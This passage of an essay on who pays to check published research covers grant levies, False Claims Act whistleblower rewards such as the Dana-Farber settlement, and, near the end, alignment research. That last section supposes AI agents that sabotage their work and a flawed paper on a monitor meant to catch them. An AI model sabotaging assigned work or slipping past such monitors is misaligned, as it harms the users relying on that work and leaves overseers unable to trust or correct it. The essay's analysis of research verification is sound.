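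The share should go into a common fund. If each research team hired its own checkers, it would have the same reason as the factories in Gujarat to pick lenient ones. A common fund could also direct money to the papers most worth checking. IFP suggests letting scientists assign votes or small bounties from such a fund to studies they want repeated, and having laboratories compete to do the work. Such a bounty pays for the check whatever the result, so the laboratory has no reason to exaggerate an error. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers could also use what they already know about which results don't work, without having to accuse anyone in public.

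A fixed share only moves the difficult choice earlier, since a funder still has to adopt it. The struggle over R3PEATS suggests that researchers would resist a levy 19 times as large that paid for checks on their own papers. A legislature could impose the levy, but it would have to specify the terms. Good Science Project notes that Congress had already required NIH to fund replication studies in its 2024 budget, and NIH met that requirement with the scheme that produced eight projects.

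### A claim on recovered money

A checker can earn money under the US False Claims Act even if no funder has budgeted for checking. The Act makes people liable if they knowingly submit false claims to the federal government, as Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains. Its "qui tam" provisions let a private person sue on the government's behalf. Her complaint stays secret while the Department of Justice investigates and decides whether to join the case. If the government recovers money, she gets up to 30% of it.

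Sholto David, who looks for manipulated images in research papers, used the Act against the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. In January 2024 he published a blog post about dozens of its papers, and the institute soon asked journals to retract six and correct many more. In April he filed a complaint covering 95 studies and listing several grants that had relied on some of them. In December 2025 the institute agreed to pay $15 million, of which David received $2,625,000 (17.5%).

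The Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations* reports that the institute admitted its researchers had used six NIH grants for work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data. Some papers reused the same image for different mice or experimental conditions, and others rotated or stretched images. The institute also admitted that another researcher had won four grants with applications that discussed one of his papers without disclosing that some of its images were misrepresented or duplicated. According to WilmerHale's *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting Federal Grant* (2025), the government argued that the institute had falsely certified that it was complying with its grant terms.

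David's reward was about 900 times ERROR's largest bonus and nearly three times the Medical Evidence Project's whole grant. One of his lawyers, Eugenie Reich, said in Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025) that most of the evidence had been "in plain sight for a long time". David gathered it and connected it to the grants, which anyone could have done. The case is therefore a fair example of the checking that a large reward can prompt, though David started looking before he had a lawsuit in mind.

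Retraction Watch also reports that more than $8.5 million of the settlement counts as restitution to the government. Typical settlements over research misconduct have been around $10 million. The largest it mentions is Duke University's, for $112.5 million, and Joseph Thomas, a former laboratory technician, received $33.8 million of that.

The Act covers fraud because it applies to false claims made "knowingly", which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. It doesn't cover a researcher who sincerely chooses a poor statistical measure or accidentally leaves five countries out of a spreadsheet. Such mistakes can mislead as many readers as a fake image, but a checker hoping for a share of a settlement has no reason to look for them, just as a bounty hunter avoids flaws that are hard to define.

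In the Dana-Farber settlement, the institute admitted that a supervising researcher had not exercised enough oversight. Reich interpreted this as a warning to senior scientists who repeatedly let through "flawed data", even where there was no misconduct. But because the parties settled, no court decided whether the institute was liable, so the case doesn't establish that carelessness is enough for liability.

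These lawsuits are also slow. Lawyers told Retraction Watch that the Dana-Farber case, which took 20 months, was unusually quick and that most take at least three years. By then, judging by IFP's citation figures, a new paper has had more than a fifth of its influence. David published his concerns before he sued, but someone who saved theirs for the complaint would leave other researchers relying on the papers while the complaint stayed secret.

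In 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, became the first to rule that the Act's reward system, known as its qui tam provisions, was unconstitutional. She drew on doubts that three Supreme Court justices had raised, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). The dispute is whether a private person who hasn't been appointed to an office may use the government's power to enforce the law.

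On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit appeals court reversed Mizelle's decision. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that the court held that the provisions don't violate the Constitution's rules on appointing officers. It left the lower court to decide whether private lawsuits take away executive power that belongs to the president, and whether they interfere with the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out. The Third and Fifth Circuits are considering similar challenges, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. Whistleblowers can still sue for now, but a checker who starts a three-year case risks the reward disappearing before the case ends.

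| Source of money | Example | Amount | Who has to agree | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary grant | Medical Evidence Project | $450,000 a year | A donor, each time the grant ends | Whatever donors don't care about |
| Fixed share of grants | 1.7% of NIH research spending (hypothetical) | $675 million a year | The funder or legislature, once | Research that other funders paid for |
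| Share of recovered money | Dana-Farber | $2.6 million to the checker, once | The defendant or a court, afterwards | Honest errors and research without US federal money |

Only the fixed share could pay for routine checks on the scale that IFP's figures justify, and no funder in these examples has adopted one. A government could use settlement money to start a fund for finding honest errors. At ERROR's rates, 5% of a $15 million settlement, or $750,000, would pay for about 260 checks.

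### Who would pay to check alignment research

The same questions apply to research on AI alignment, where it is unclear whether any funder has paid people specifically to find errors in published work, though several schemes come close. The Alignment Research Center looked for flaws in the proposals it received, but it paid the people who wrote the proposals. METR's donors support its criticism of companies' risk reports. Rege's proposed bounty would cover machine learning papers generally. Nature reported that by August 2024 ERROR had applied to the Swiss National Science Foundation for money to extend its checks to AI research.

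Suppose a paper reports that a monitoring method reliably catches AI agents that sabotage their work, but a coding error has inflated the result. Researchers who believe the result may waste grants extending the method, and their funders bear that loss. An AI company may also rely on the method to decide that a model is safe to release. If the model then does serious damage, the company loses some money and trust, but its customers and the public could lose far more.

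Some rough numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the paper contains a major error, a 50% chance that a check finds it and a 20% chance that the company changes its plans as a result. If it doesn't, there is a 1% chance that the error leads to a disaster that costs the company $50 million and everyone else $5 billion. The check is worth

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 × $50 million = $5,000

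to the company, but about $505,000 to everyone together. If it costs $20,000, the company has no selfish reason to buy it, although it would repay its cost 25 times over.

The company may even prefer not to find some errors. A result that makes its model look safe can help it release the model sooner, while a result that makes the model look dangerous could delay the release by months. The company therefore has a good reason to pay for a careful check of the alarming result and leave the reassuring one alone. Errors that make a model look safe would then last longer than errors that make it look dangerous, even if researchers made both equally often.

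The False Claims Act would help only if someone had knowingly made a false safety claim to obtain federal money. It would not cover an honest coding error, even one that did serious damage.

Alignment research has some advantages over psychology or medicine. Machine learning researchers often publish their code, so a checker may need neither the authors' permission nor a laboratory. A few funders also pay for a large part of the work, and Open Philanthropy, the Medical Evidence Project's donor, has been one of the biggest. A funder that supports half of a small field pays for about half of the research wasted when one of the field's main results is wrong, so it has a stronger financial reason to check than a foundation that supports a small part of biomedicine.

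If such a funder gave out $10 million a year for alignment research and set aside 2% for checking, the $200,000 would pay for 20 checks a year at $10,000 each. That would be enough to cover the results that other teams and AI companies were starting to rely on. The funder would have to agree with its grantees beforehand on what counts as an error, and let the checkers publish their findings even when they find flaws in work it chose to fund.
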